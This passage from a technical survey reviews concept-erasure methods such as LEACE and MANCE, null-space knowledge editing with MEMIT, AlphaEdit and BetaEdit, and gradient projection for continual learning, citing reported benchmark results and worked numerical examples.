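The effect of erasing a concept can depend on which classifier uses the activations afterward. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the last-layer activations of BERT, an early transformer, and used the edited activations to predict people's professions from their biographies. With the original profession classifier, the typical gap between the shares of men and women whose profession it identified correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased activations raised the gap to 0.158, although linear guardedness still held. Accuracy changed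 little, from 79.3% before erasure to 77.3% after it and 78.1% after refitting.

### Damage to other information

In real models, INLP can delete far too much. To erase 18 part-of-speech labels from one layer of BERT, Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds of INLP. This removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common label. The damage would probably have led a researcher using INLP alone to misjudge where BERT relies on parts of speech. INLP hurt word prediction most at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect until layer 8 and hurt it most at layer 11.

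Citing earlier work, Belrose and colleagues add that INLP damages useful parts of the activation that are orthogonal to the concept. Applying it at several layers reduces a transformer's output to gibberish.

LEACE's smaller edits make it possible to erase a concept at every layer, a procedure that Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. It fits and applies an eraser at the first layer, then runs the next layer on the erased activations before fitting that layer's eraser, and so on through the model. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model could fail because each eraser changes the activations that later layers receive.

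Researchers scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models and measured the loss in bits per byte of text. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69, so the model uses the concept's directions. But spectral attribute removal (SAL), which deletes the cross-covariance directions with an ordinary orthogonal projection, raised the loss to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting tokens by their frequency alone.

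Both methods remove the same linear information, so the difference between 1.73 and 3.24 must come from the side effects of the projection. Some of the rise under LEACE may be damage too, since scrubbing with LEACE also left the loss above the frequency baseline in three of the four Pythia models.

An oblique projection such as LEACE can lengthen a vector, for example by turning (1, 0) into (1, 1), while a Euclidean orthogonal projection never does. At certain layers of some models, this made the activations grow until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues prevented this by mixing LEACE with SAL just enough to stop the total variance from growing. The mixture is still linearly guarded, because both maps send the cross-covariance to zero.

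Erasing a concept can do little harm when no further layers follow. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, applied LEACE to document embeddings, the vectors that search systems compare to find similar texts. With one multilingual model, they erased information about language from the embeddings of Swiss court case summaries. The share of German–Italian pairs in which a search using one summary ranked its counterpart first rose from 0.18 to 0.83.

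To check for damage elsewhere, they applied two erasers trained to remove a document's source to the embeddings of two models on unrelated tasks. Average performance did not fall on legal or news retrieval, or on eight tests of sentence similarity. This is good evidence that removing one direction from several hundred can be harmless. But damage was less likely in this test because the finished embeddings were compared without passing through another nonlinear layer, and the tasks were unlikely to depend much on the erased source.

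Erasing a concept can do large damage when the task is closely tied to it. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, compared erasers on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of task label and concept with the worst results. Erasing the unwanted concept with LEACE lowered worst-group accuracy from 56.54% to 13.71%, and INLP lowered it to 27.88%. On a task with tweets, however, LEACE raised it from 39.20% to 50.45%.

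Pont and Garth define interference between two concepts as the share of one concept's predictability that is lost when LEACE erases the other. They trained a transformation to reduce interference between the task and the unwanted concept. When they applied it before LEACE, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after erasure was 74.45%. The earlier collapse therefore came largely from how the original activations encoded the two concepts together, which an eraser fitted only to the unwanted concept can't take into account.

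### Preserving a chosen task

Holsteg and colleagues respond to this problem with SPLINCE (also written SPLICE), an eraser that takes the task into account. Like LEACE, it uses a projection Q with Qc = 0, where c is the cross-covariance with the unwanted concept. It also requires Qt = t, where t is the cross-covariance with the task label, and makes the smallest change that satisfies both conditions. The conditions are compatible as long as the concept and the task don't share a direction.

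An edit can preserve the covariance between a readout's output and its target while making the predictions worse. In the example above, suppose the task is to predict y = x₁ − z. A fixed readout with weights (2, −1) does this exactly, and the covariance between its output and y is 2. After LEACE, the readout returns x₁, and the covariance falls to 1. SPLINCE instead deletes the second coordinate, so the readout returns 2x₁ and the covariance stays at 2, but the mean squared error is 2, compared with 1 after LEACE.

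Holsteg and colleagues tested SPLINCE on the last layer of three Llama models, using sentences about professions. They estimated how much the odds of "he" over "she" depended on stereotypes (as with "plumber") and on factual gender (as with "waitress"). In Llama 2 7B, each extra point on the stereotype scale originally multiplied the odds by 3.59. LEACE reduced this factor to 0.85 and SPLINCE to 0.79, both close to 1, the value for no effect. The factor for factual gender was 15.71 before erasure, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLINCE, so SPLINCE kept the factual signal but made it much stronger than it was originally. In Llama 3 8B, SPLINCE lowered the factor for factual gender from 19.02 to 13.43, but kept more of the factual signal than LEACE, which lowered it to 7.68.

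SPLINCE loses its advantage over LEACE if the linear classifier that follows is retrained without regularization (a penalty on large weights). Holsteg and colleagues prove that any two projections that remove the same subspace then lead to identical predictions, because the new weights compensate for the difference between the projections. In Pont and Garth's comparison, SPLINCE and LEACE scored the same on three of four datasets, which fits this theorem. SPLINCE is therefore most useful when the later weights are frozen, as in a language model. Even there it sometimes fails in middle layers, and Holsteg and colleagues have no theory that predicts when it will beat LEACE.

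### Erasing what nonlinear classifiers can read

If activations have the same distribution for every value of the concept, no later computation can recover the concept from an activation alone. Equal averages are not enough to stop nonlinear classifiers from recovering it.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which pursues this goal with an orthogonal projection. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and the projection is trained to make the groups' distributions as similar as possible. It would have to delete the reading with values ±1 and ±3 entirely. Because training may leave small differences between the averages, a second version first removes the linear information with an orthogonal variant of LEACE. In Pont and Garth's comparison, LEOPARD's worst-group accuracy was within half a point of LEACE's on all four datasets, including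 13.71% on Waterbirds. But they matched the methods on linear leakage, so these scores don't show how much full nonlinear erasure would lower accuracy.

Obliviator, from Akbari and colleagues, trains a series of small networks instead of projecting in the original space. The networks are trained to reduce a measure of their outputs' statistical dependence on the concept while maintaining dependence on the task and the original activations. Between rounds, Obliviator rearranges the features so that useful information is easier to keep. On fine-tuned BERT activations from three datasets, nonlinear classifiers could still predict the concept with accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier method, but only close to chance after Obliviator. Task accuracy fell slightly for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model when Obliviator had access to the task labels, and fell more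 for BERT.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) attribute much of the damage from erasure to edits that push activations to values natural text would not produce. Their method trains a small neural network to predict the concept and finds the change that would most affect its prediction. It keeps only the part of that change that lies along the main directions in which the nearest activations from natural inputs vary, and limits the size of the step. After many such steps, with periodic retraining of the network, the concept becomes hard to predict. The strongest variant, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the largest differences in covariance between the groups.

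The experiments covered 13 language models and three concepts (sycophancy, gender and safety), 39 settings in all. Each experiment limited how much accuracy on a related control concept could fall, then measured how far a new nonlinear classifier stayed above the majority-class baseline.

| Method | Leakage, loss of at most 1 point | Leakage, loss of at most 3 points | Settings at chance, 3-point limit |
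|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 13.8 | 7 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |

Leakage is in percentage points, and the last column counts only settings in which the method stayed within the limit. LEACE leaves 18 points of leakage because nonlinear information can survive linear guardedness. Linear methods were enough for sycophancy. Gender was harder to remove because the control concept, profession, is correlated with it. With a limit of 5 points, MANCE++ reached chance on gender in 12 of the 13 models, and Obliviator did so in none.

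A variant of MANCE++ that took steps of similar size in unrestricted directions left 6 to 10 points of leakage, so following the natural activations seems to help. Unlike LEACE, MANCE comes with no proof. Avitan and colleagues note that their results depend on one kind of classifier and on the control concepts they chose, so a stronger classifier might still detect the concept.

### Readable information and generated text

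All these scores measure what a classifier can predict from an activation. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, an October 2026 study by Razdan and Balamurugan, measured this separately from the text that a model generates. They call the accuracy of a newly trained linear classifier "linear accessibility". Across three models and seven behaviors, including sycophancy and hallucination, average linear accessibility was 0.893 before any edit, where chance is 0.5. Removing one direction with LEACE lowered it to 0.663, and removing 20 with INLP lowered it to 0.669, while removing a single random direction had no effect. LEACE probably fell short of its theoretical guarantee because it was fitted on only 120 examples and tested on others.

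Razdan and Balamurugan also studied a soft filter, which shrinks the activation along some directions without deleting any, then doubles the result. Because this can be undone, a new linear classifier can adjust its weights to compensate, and accuracy stayed at 0.893. To isolate the filter's effect on text, they compared it with an edit that doubled the activation without shrinking any directions. Both edits preserve what a linear classifier can read from the activation, but with the same questions and random seeds, 285 of 480 pairs of responses differed.

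The differences had no consistent direction. Across twelve combinations of model and behavior, the average behavior score changed by −4.75 to 5.25 points out of 100, and every confidence interval included zero. Two edits can therefore leave a concept equally readable and still produce different text. Razdan and Balamurugan generated no responses after applying LEACE or INLP, so their study can't show whether making a concept less readable would change the behavior.

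## Knowledge edits confined to a null space

Correcting a single fact, unlike erasing a concept, should affect only the few inputs that call for that fact, so an editing method can aim to leave the model's behavior on all other inputs unchanged. AlphaEdit is designed to do this by confining edits to a null space, but that null space is only approximate, and small errors add up over thousands of edits.

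### A layer as a store of facts

Knowledge editors usually change the second matrix of an MLP (W₂ earlier, W from here on), which they treat as a lookup table of keys and values. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the key k is the vector that enters W at the last token of "Michael Jordan". The value Wk adds information about him to the residual stream, from which attention in later layers can retrieve "basketball". To change the answer to "baseball", an editor looks for an update Δ such that (W + Δ)k equals a suitable new value.

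*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) does this for thousands of facts at once with a method called MEMIT. For each fact, gradient descent first finds a change to the activation at the last subject token that makes the model produce the new answer after various opening texts. MEMIT then spreads this change over several layers (3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J), starting with the lowest. It recomputes the keys before editing each layer, because updating one layer changes the inputs to all later layers.

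Within a layer, the update solves a least-squares problem. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys of existing facts and those of V₀ their values, and let K₁ and V₁ hold the new facts. Meng and colleagues assume that pretraining has already made W the best fit to the existing pairs, which means that

WK₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ

The edited matrix should be the best fit to the old and new pairs together:

(W + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ

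Subtracting the first equation from the second and solving for Δ gives

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here R = V₁ − WK₁ is the gap between the new values and what the layer returned before the edit, and C₀ is K₀K₀ᵀ. The formula needs only C₀, not a list of everything the model knows, which nobody has. MEMIT estimates C₀ by averaging kkᵀ over the keys k that a sample of text produces, then multiplying by a weight, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly to protect existing knowledge. ROME, an earlier method, forces an exact fit to one new fact at a time. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that the two methods have the same objective and differ in whether the new fact is a strict constraint or a term in the least-squares sum.

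When Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch, the model gave the new answer in 96.7% of cases, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. With ROME, which had to insert the same facts one after another, the model gave the new answer in 21.0% of cases, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

MEMIT also fails when the edits come one at a time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, made 10,000 consecutive edits with ROME, MEMIT and a method related to MEMIT. The models then answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. Most of the editing methods they tested preserved the models' general abilities for only a few dozen edits.

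### AlphaEdit's projected update

MEMIT has to compromise between old and new facts, because they compete in the same sum. Fang and colleagues remove the competition by replacing Δ with ΔP, where P projects onto the directions that the protected keys don't use. Since ΔPK₀ = 0, the term for old facts drops out of the objective, and AlphaEdit minimizes

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The first term fits the new facts. The second keeps the update small, and the third protects facts from earlier edits, whose keys are the columns of Kₚ. The solution is

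ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Fang and colleagues compute P from the keys of 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia. They work with K₀K₀ᵀ, which is much smaller than K₀ and has the same null space. If xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, then xᵀK₀K₀ᵀx, the squared length of K₀ᵀx, is also 0, so K₀ᵀx = 0. P doesn't depend on the new facts, so one computation per layer is enough for any number of edits.

The AlphaEdit paper reports tests on CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts, with 2,000 edits made in batches of 100. After editing with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% after editing with MEMIT. The difference was much smaller on GPT-J, where AlphaEdit scored 99.8% and MEMIT 98.6%. Adding the null-space projection to three other editors, including MEMIT, improved their editing scores by 28% on average.

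Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and we leave out the term that keeps the update small. The protected key is (1, 0), so P keeps only the second coordinate. The edit should raise the output on the key (0.6, 0.8) by 1. The update must have the form (0, a) with 0.8a = 1, so it is (0, 1.25). The output on (1, 0) doesn't change, but the output on (0, 1), which was neither protected nor edited, rises by 1.25. That is more than the intended change on the edited key. Some facts should change along with an edit, but the projection doesn't depend on which ones.

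MEMIT's formula gives exactly the same update here. If the protected keys leave enough dimensions free, ordinary least squares can fit the new fact perfectly without disturbing the old ones, so the projection adds nothing. The two methods differ only when the protected keys span the whole space.

### Leakage from an approximate null space

In real models, the protected keys usually span the whole space. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank, so its true null space contains only the zero vector, and exact protection would rule out every update. AlphaEdit avoids this by treating eigenvalues below a threshold, such as 0.02, as zero. *EvoEdit* (2025), a related method, does the same.

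The difficulty also arises outside language models. *When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers* (2026) examines edits to models that score possible facts about the entities in a database. An update with 256 adjustable numbers can leave a set of scores exactly unchanged only if those scores impose fewer than 256 independent constraints. For 15 of the 16 relations with at least 1,000 protected facts, the scores imposed all 256 constraints, so exact preservation was impossible.

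To see what the threshold does, suppose the protected keys in the example are instead (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1). The average squared entry is 0.99 for the first coordinate and 0.01 for the second. With a threshold of 0.02, the second coordinate counts as empty, so P and the update (0, 1.25) stay the same. But the update now changes the output on (0.995, 0.1) by about 0.125. Eight such edits in the same direction change it by 1, as much as a deliberate edit would.

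Liu and colleagues define leakage as ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖, the total change in the values the layer returns for protected keys. They measured it in Llama 3 8B over 2,000 consecutive CounterFact edits. Although only AlphaEdit has the guarantee, its leakage grew throughout and was often larger than MEMIT's.

The likely reason is that AlphaEdit drops the penalty for changing protected outputs, so nothing limits the changes that still get through. MEMIT keeps the penalty. With a weight of 10 on the two protected keys in the example, it raises the output on the edited key by only 0.76 and changes the output on (0.995, 0.1) by 0.10 rather than 0.125. A larger weight would shrink both changes further, so MEMIT reduces leakage but also weakens the edits.

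This also makes it harder to say why AlphaEdit did so well in the original tests. *FisherEdit* (2026) lists three possible causes (the projection, the regularization strength, and the threshold) and sets up ablations to separate them.

### Nearby facts, long sequences and other abilities

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the original code and confirmed the main editing scores. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, however, specificity fell from 89.5% to 69.0% on CounterFact, while on ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, it went from 31.9% to 32.9%. CounterFact tests specificity by asking about the same relation for subjects closely related to the edited one, whereas ZsRE asks an unrelated question. AlphaEdit therefore seems to protect unrelated facts much better than closely related ones, which makes sense if related subjects have similar keys. The loss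 on CounterFact was smaller for other models, at about 12 points for GPT-2 XL, 8 for GPT-J and 4 for Qwen2.5-3B.

Fang and colleagues stopped at 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 and found that results were stable up to 3,000 edits, then declined after about 5,000. They also tested abilities unrelated to the edited facts, using F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

On BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions about short passages, Llama 3 8B started above 0.8, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits and ended below 0.1. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, it declined gradually to the level of the older GPT models, which had done poorly from the start. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests but answers harmless ones that only sound dangerous, Llama 3 8B held steady until about 5,000 edits and then fell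 sharply to the level of the other models. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1. GPT-J was much more robust, though its scores on some of these tests were low to begin with.

The decline at 5,000 edits may not be real for GPT-J. At that point, all four models in the long test preferred the new answer to the old one in 48% to 49% of cases, which is about chance, but GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it recovered or the evaluation went wrong. The experiments with BetaEdit suggest the evaluation went wrong, because GPT-J still gave the new answer in 95.9% of cases after 5,000 edits with AlphaEdit, on a stricter measure that requires the new answer to be the most probable of all. The same experiments confirm the collapse of Llama 3 8B, which scored zero after the same number of edits.

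In the reproduction, the edited models also produced incoherent text, even where the editing scores matched the original ones. Those scores compare the probabilities of short answers, so they can miss damage to longer output. Suresh and Hariharan found a probable fault in the code that generates the text, but the problem remained after they worked around it, and they couldn't determine whether the edits caused the incoherence.

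AlphaEdit hardly worked on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, which preferred the new answer in only 49% and 45% of cases. For Gemma 2, Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the normalization after each MLP invalidates the assumptions behind the projection. It could well interfere with the calculation of the new value, since it rescales the layer's output before that output enters the residual stream. But because the normalization comes after the edited layer, it can't undo the protection of a key whose output hasn't changed.

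### Interference between overlapping keys

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, trace the damage from long editing sequences to overlap between keys. They start from ROME's formula. Suppose that edit i has the key kᵢ and changes the value there by δᵢ. After n edits, the output on some other key kⱼ has changed by

Σᵢ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ

with

p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ

where C = KKᵀ is computed from the keys of existing facts. The coefficient p is the fraction of an edit that spills over to another key. It is 1 for the edited key itself and 0 for a key that is orthogonal to it under the inner product given by C⁻¹, much as with LEACE. To edit one fact without affecting any other, p would have to be zero for every other key.

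The same expression holds for a single edit with AlphaEdit, with P in place of C⁻¹, if we again ignore the term that keeps the update small. In the example, p is 0.8/0.64 = 1.25 for the unlisted input (0, 1) and 0.08/0.64 = 0.125 for the protected key (0.995, 0.1). The projection removes overlap along the protected directions, but keys can still overlap in the remaining directions.

Hu and colleagues computed p for all pairs among 128 facts in eleven models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. They found overlap in every layer of every model. Most coefficients were close to zero, with a long tail of large ones, and larger models had less overlap. The keys looked nearly orthogonal under the C⁻¹ inner product, but under the ordinary one the angles between them showed no tendency toward 90 degrees. Checking for right angles in the raw activations would therefore mislead an editor about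 which facts this formula disturbs.

Their most striking example is a pair of Russian writers, Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, for whom p was above 0.95 in the first layer of four models. An edit there that makes French the native language of one would do the same for the other. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the two pieces of knowledge are closely related. The first layer may exaggerate the problem, though. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" have a coefficient of 1.00 in the first layer of GPT-J, and their most obvious similarity is their ending. Editors read the key at the last token of the subject, and GPT-J's first MLP receives no information from earlier tokens, so two names that end in the same token would have the same key. Editors usually choose somewhat later layers, where attention has added information from earlier tokens that can distinguish the names.

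Hu and colleagues expect interference to grow in proportion to the number of edits, as in the example with eight similar edits, but it may grow more slowly. They found coefficients centered on zero, and contributions of random sign would partly cancel. If the typical coefficient were 0.01, about what random directions in several thousand dimensions would produce, 10,000 edits would add up to roughly one full-sized change rather than a hundred. Edits that share a subject or a relation are less likely to cancel because their keys overlap more and in the same direction.

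### Protecting earlier edits

In the formula that Hu and colleagues analyze, C stays the same throughout, so nothing protects facts from earlier edits. History-aware editing adds the keys of those edits to the formula. For one fact at a time, MEMIT's update at step t becomes

Δₜ = rₜkₜᵀ(kₜkₜᵀ + Σₛ kₛkₛᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

where rₜ is the gap between the new value and the current output, and the sum runs over all earlier edits s. Changing the output on an earlier key now has a cost, which pushes the new update away from directions that earlier edits have used. The term with Kₚ in AlphaEdit's objective serves the same purpose.

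Earlier edits survive better this way, as expected, but so do the model's general abilities, which nothing new in the formula protects. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a smaller total change in the weights. The squared size of a sum of updates is the sum of their squared sizes plus twice the sum of the inner products of all pairs. So 2,000 updates of size 1 add up to a change of size 2,000 if they all point the same way, but only √2000, or about 45, if they are orthogonal to one another. A smaller total also limits the damage to inputs that nobody listed, since the change in the output on an input k can't exceed the size of the total update times the length of k.

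The total change is provably smaller with history than without it, as long as no two updates have a negative inner product. This assumption excludes cases such as two edits that give France different capitals, where the second could partly undo the first.

Simply making the updates smaller doesn't work as well. Liu and colleagues tried doubling MEMIT's weight on existing knowledge, replacing the keys of earlier edits with randomly chosen ones, and deleting the smallest entries of each update. All three reduced the total change somewhat but also made the edits less successful. The benefit of the history therefore depends on protecting the particular keys that earlier edits used.

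BetaEdit keeps AlphaEdit's projection but restores MEMIT's penalty for changing protected outputs, so that any change the approximate null space lets through is still penalized. It also recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits so that the projection covers the keys of earlier edits as well as the original ones. EvoEdit also updates the projection as edits accumulate.

The table gives the share of CounterFact edits for which the new answer was the most probable. The researchers made one edit at a time and used history-aware updates for all three methods.

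| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5,000 | 85.3% | 0.0% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2% | 82.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5,000 | 87.1% | 0.0% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.2% |

At 5,000 edits, MEMIT, which uses a penalty but no projection, did far better than AlphaEdit, which uses a projection but no penalty, on Qwen3-4B and Llama 3 8B, but worse on GPT-J. BetaEdit adds both a penalty and a recomputed projection. On Llama 3 8B, removing either one reduced the score after 5,000 edits to zero, while on GPT-J it changed the score by less than a point. The penalty's weight also needs tuning, because too small a weight lets the model collapse and too large a weight blocks the edits.

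After 10,000 edits with BetaEdit, Llama 3 8B still scored 57.4% on MMLU, while models that had collapsed scored 10%. Closely related facts were less well preserved. On CounterFact, which tests them, specificity fell from 21.8% to 10.2% for Llama 3 8B and from 14.0% to 3.8% for Qwen3-4B. These figures are much lower than those in the reproducibility study because the correct answer has to be the most probable of all. On ZsRE, which measures specificity with unrelated questions, Llama 3 8B rose from 37.2% to 43.9%. BetaEdit thus largely prevents general collapse, but like AlphaEdit, it preserves distant facts better than closely related ones.

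History-aware updates also depend on later keys differing from earlier ones. Both datasets mostly give each edit its own subject, and editors read the key at the subject's last token. When Liu and colleagues instead read it at the prompt's last token, often a common word such as "is", many edits had similar keys. On Llama 3 8B, this lowered the success rate after 300 edits from 96.8% to 54.7%, and the rate was zero by 2,000 edits. They expect similar trouble when several edits concern the same subject. A company that keeps updating a model's knowledge of its own products would make such edits.

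### Merging separately edited models

Null-space protection can also fail when several parties edit copies of a model and combine the results. Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, consider institutions such as hospitals that want a shared model but can't show one another their edits. Each makes its own updates with AlphaEdit, and a server merges them. If every Δᵢ leaves the protected keys alone, so does their sum or average. But a simple average over ten institutions shrinks each one's edits to a tenth. CollabEdit, an existing method for merging edits, therefore weights each update with a matrix:

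Δ = Σᵢ ΔᵢMᵢ, with Mᵢ = Cᵢ(Σⱼ Cⱼ)⁻¹

where Cᵢ = KᵢKᵢᵀ comes from the keys of institution i. On a protected key k, each term gives ΔᵢMᵢk. The update Δᵢ vanishes on k, but Mᵢk is generally a different vector, and Δᵢ needn't vanish on that one.

The earlier example shows the effect. With (1, 0) protected, the first institution raises the output on (0.6, 0.8) by 1 with the update (0, 1.25). The second raises the output on (0, 1) by 1 with the update (0, 1). CollabEdit's weights turn these updates into (5/3, 0) and (−4/3, 1), which sum to (1/3, 1). The merged update makes both edits exactly, but it changes the output on the protected key by 1/3, although neither institution's update changed it.

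In real models, the edits also get worse. CollabEdit's weights work for MEMIT because they cancel the inverse matrix in MEMIT's formula and replace it with the correct one for all the edits. AlphaEdit's formula contains a different inverse, so these weights don't cancel it. In FedAlphaEdit, each institution sends its update together with PKᵢKᵢᵀP, the part of its key statistics that lies in the approximate null space, and the server uses these to compute weights that do cancel AlphaEdit's inverse. Sugawara and Okada prove that a single round of merging then gives the same result as making all the edits in one place, as long as every institution computes keys from the same state of the model. In the example, the merged update is about (0, 1.10). It leaves the output on the protected key (1, 0) unchanged and raises the outputs on the two edited keys by 0.88 and 1.10. This is a compromise, because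 the two edits can't both be exact without changing the output on the protected key.

The test used GPT-2 XL and 5,000 CounterFact edits, which were divided among ten institutions for the merged versions. The last column gives the size of the part of the update outside the approximate null space, relative to the whole update.

| Method | Edit success | Specificity | Outside the null space |
|---|---|---|---|
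| AlphaEdit in one place | 97.1% | 64.4% | about 0% |
| MEMIT in one place | 90.8% | 64.4% | 26.6% |
| AlphaEdit, merged with CollabEdit | 79.7% | 60.2% | 14% |
| AlphaEdit, simple average | 31.2% | 77.2% | about 0% |
| FedAlphaEdit | 94.7% | 66.4% | about 0% |

CollabEdit's merge did more damage as more institutions took part, with edit success falling from 93.8% with two institutions to 79.7% with ten. The simple average has the highest specificity mainly because it hardly edits the model.

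In the first two rows, MEMIT put more than a quarter of its update, by size, outside the null space, yet its specificity was the same as AlphaEdit's. Confining the edits did not measurably protect facts close to the edited ones here. AlphaEdit's advantage was that its edits succeeded more often. This fits the pattern for near and distant facts in the other experiments. The null space is computed from a general sample of Wikipedia facts, and a fact close to the edited one can easily lie in directions that the sample barely uses.

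FedAlphaEdit still scored 2.4 points lower than making all the edits in one place. Sugawara and Okada attribute the gap to editing several layers. Each institution's changes to the lower layers alter the keys that reach the higher ones, so the institutions no longer compute their keys from the same state of the model. When Sugawara and Okada edited only one layer, edit success came within 0.1 points of the score for making all the edits in one place.

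## Gradient projection in continual learning

Teaching a network a whole new task, rather than a single fact, takes thousands of training steps. In continual learning, developers usually train without access to the data from earlier tasks. Each step lowers the loss on the current data. Because that loss doesn't include errors on earlier tasks, training can undo what the network learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

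In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) trained a network on five versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one after another, with the pixels shuffled in a different order for each version. After training on the fifth version, the network correctly classified 60.6% of digits from the first, compared with 93.2% for a network trained on all five together.

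Gradient projection methods remove the part of each weight update that would disturb earlier tasks. Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD) protects the network's final outputs, while Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) and Adam-NSCL protect the output of every layer.

### Protecting old outputs to first order

Let f(x; w) be the score that a network with weights w gives to the correct label of an old example x, and let ∇f be its gradient with respect to the weights. After each task, OGD computes the gradients for some of its examples, converts them into mutually orthogonal vectors v₁, …, vₙ that span the same space, and stores them. On later tasks it replaces the gradient g of the new loss with

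g̃ = g − Σᵢ (gᵀvᵢ / vᵢᵀvᵢ) vᵢ

and updates the weights to w − ηg̃, where η is the learning rate. The network can still learn, because g̃ᵀg equals the squared length of g̃. A small enough step therefore lowers the new loss unless the projection has removed the whole gradient.

The effect on an old score is

f(x; w − ηg̃) = f(x; w) − η∇fᵀg̃ + terms of order η²

The projection makes the middle term zero if ∇f lies in the stored space, but the other terms remain. For example, a network with two weights and the output f = w₁w₂x outputs 1 when w = (1, 1) and x = 1. The stored gradient is (1, 1), so OGD allows the step (0.1, −0.1), which changes the output only slightly, to 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Ten such steps lead to the weights (2, 0) and an output of 0, although every step was orthogonal to the stored gradient. The true gradient changes direction as the weights move, and at (1.5, 0.5) it is (0.5,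 1.5).

OGD's protection is therefore local. For this reason, Farajtabar and colleagues used a small learning rate, and they report that larger ones make the method worse. They store gradients of the outputs rather than the loss because the loss gradient is close to zero for examples the network already classifies well and so carries little information about what to protect.

With 200 stored gradients, OGD raised accuracy on the first of the five shuffled tasks from 60.6% to 79.5%. A method that stored 200 old examples instead of gradients reached 85.5%. OGD did better when each task was to tell two digits apart. It kept 98.6% accuracy on the first pair, compared with 88.2% for ordinary training.

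Longer task sequences are harder for OGD. In *ONG*, Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati (2025) used OGD to train a network on 15 shuffled tasks. The network then scored 93.4% on the last task but only 38.9% on the first. A variant called OGD+, which keeps some old examples and recomputes their gradients at the current weights after each task, scored 74.7% on the first task. This suggests that outdated gradients caused much of the forgetting.

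### Protecting old activations

*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) introduces GPM, a method based on how a layer's gradients depend on its inputs. For a layer that computes Wx, the gradient of the loss on one example with respect to W is δxᵀ, where δ is an error signal from the later layers. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of x, so training changes each row of W only within the span of the layer's inputs.

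After each task, GPM collects a sample of the activations that enter a layer and finds the directions that hold most of their energy (sum of squares). It keeps as few directions as it needs to reach a threshold, and stores them as the orthonormal columns of a matrix M. On later tasks, it replaces the layer's gradient G with

G − GMMᵀ

Every such update maps any old input x in the span of M to zero, so the layer's output for x does not change. Because this is zero-change protection, it holds for steps of any size and through all later layers. When another task ends, GPM subtracts the part of that task's activations that M already covers, then adds new directions to M until the threshold is met for that task too.

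GPM is also stricter than OGD. In the two-weight network, each layer receives a single number, so GPM would freeze both weights. OGD lets them move because it only has to preserve their product.

Adam-NSCL, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, chooses the free directions instead of the protected ones. It computes the covariance of each layer's old inputs and looks for directions in which they have almost no energy. *Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning* (2021) writes the update as

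W ← W − αPg, with P = UUᵀ

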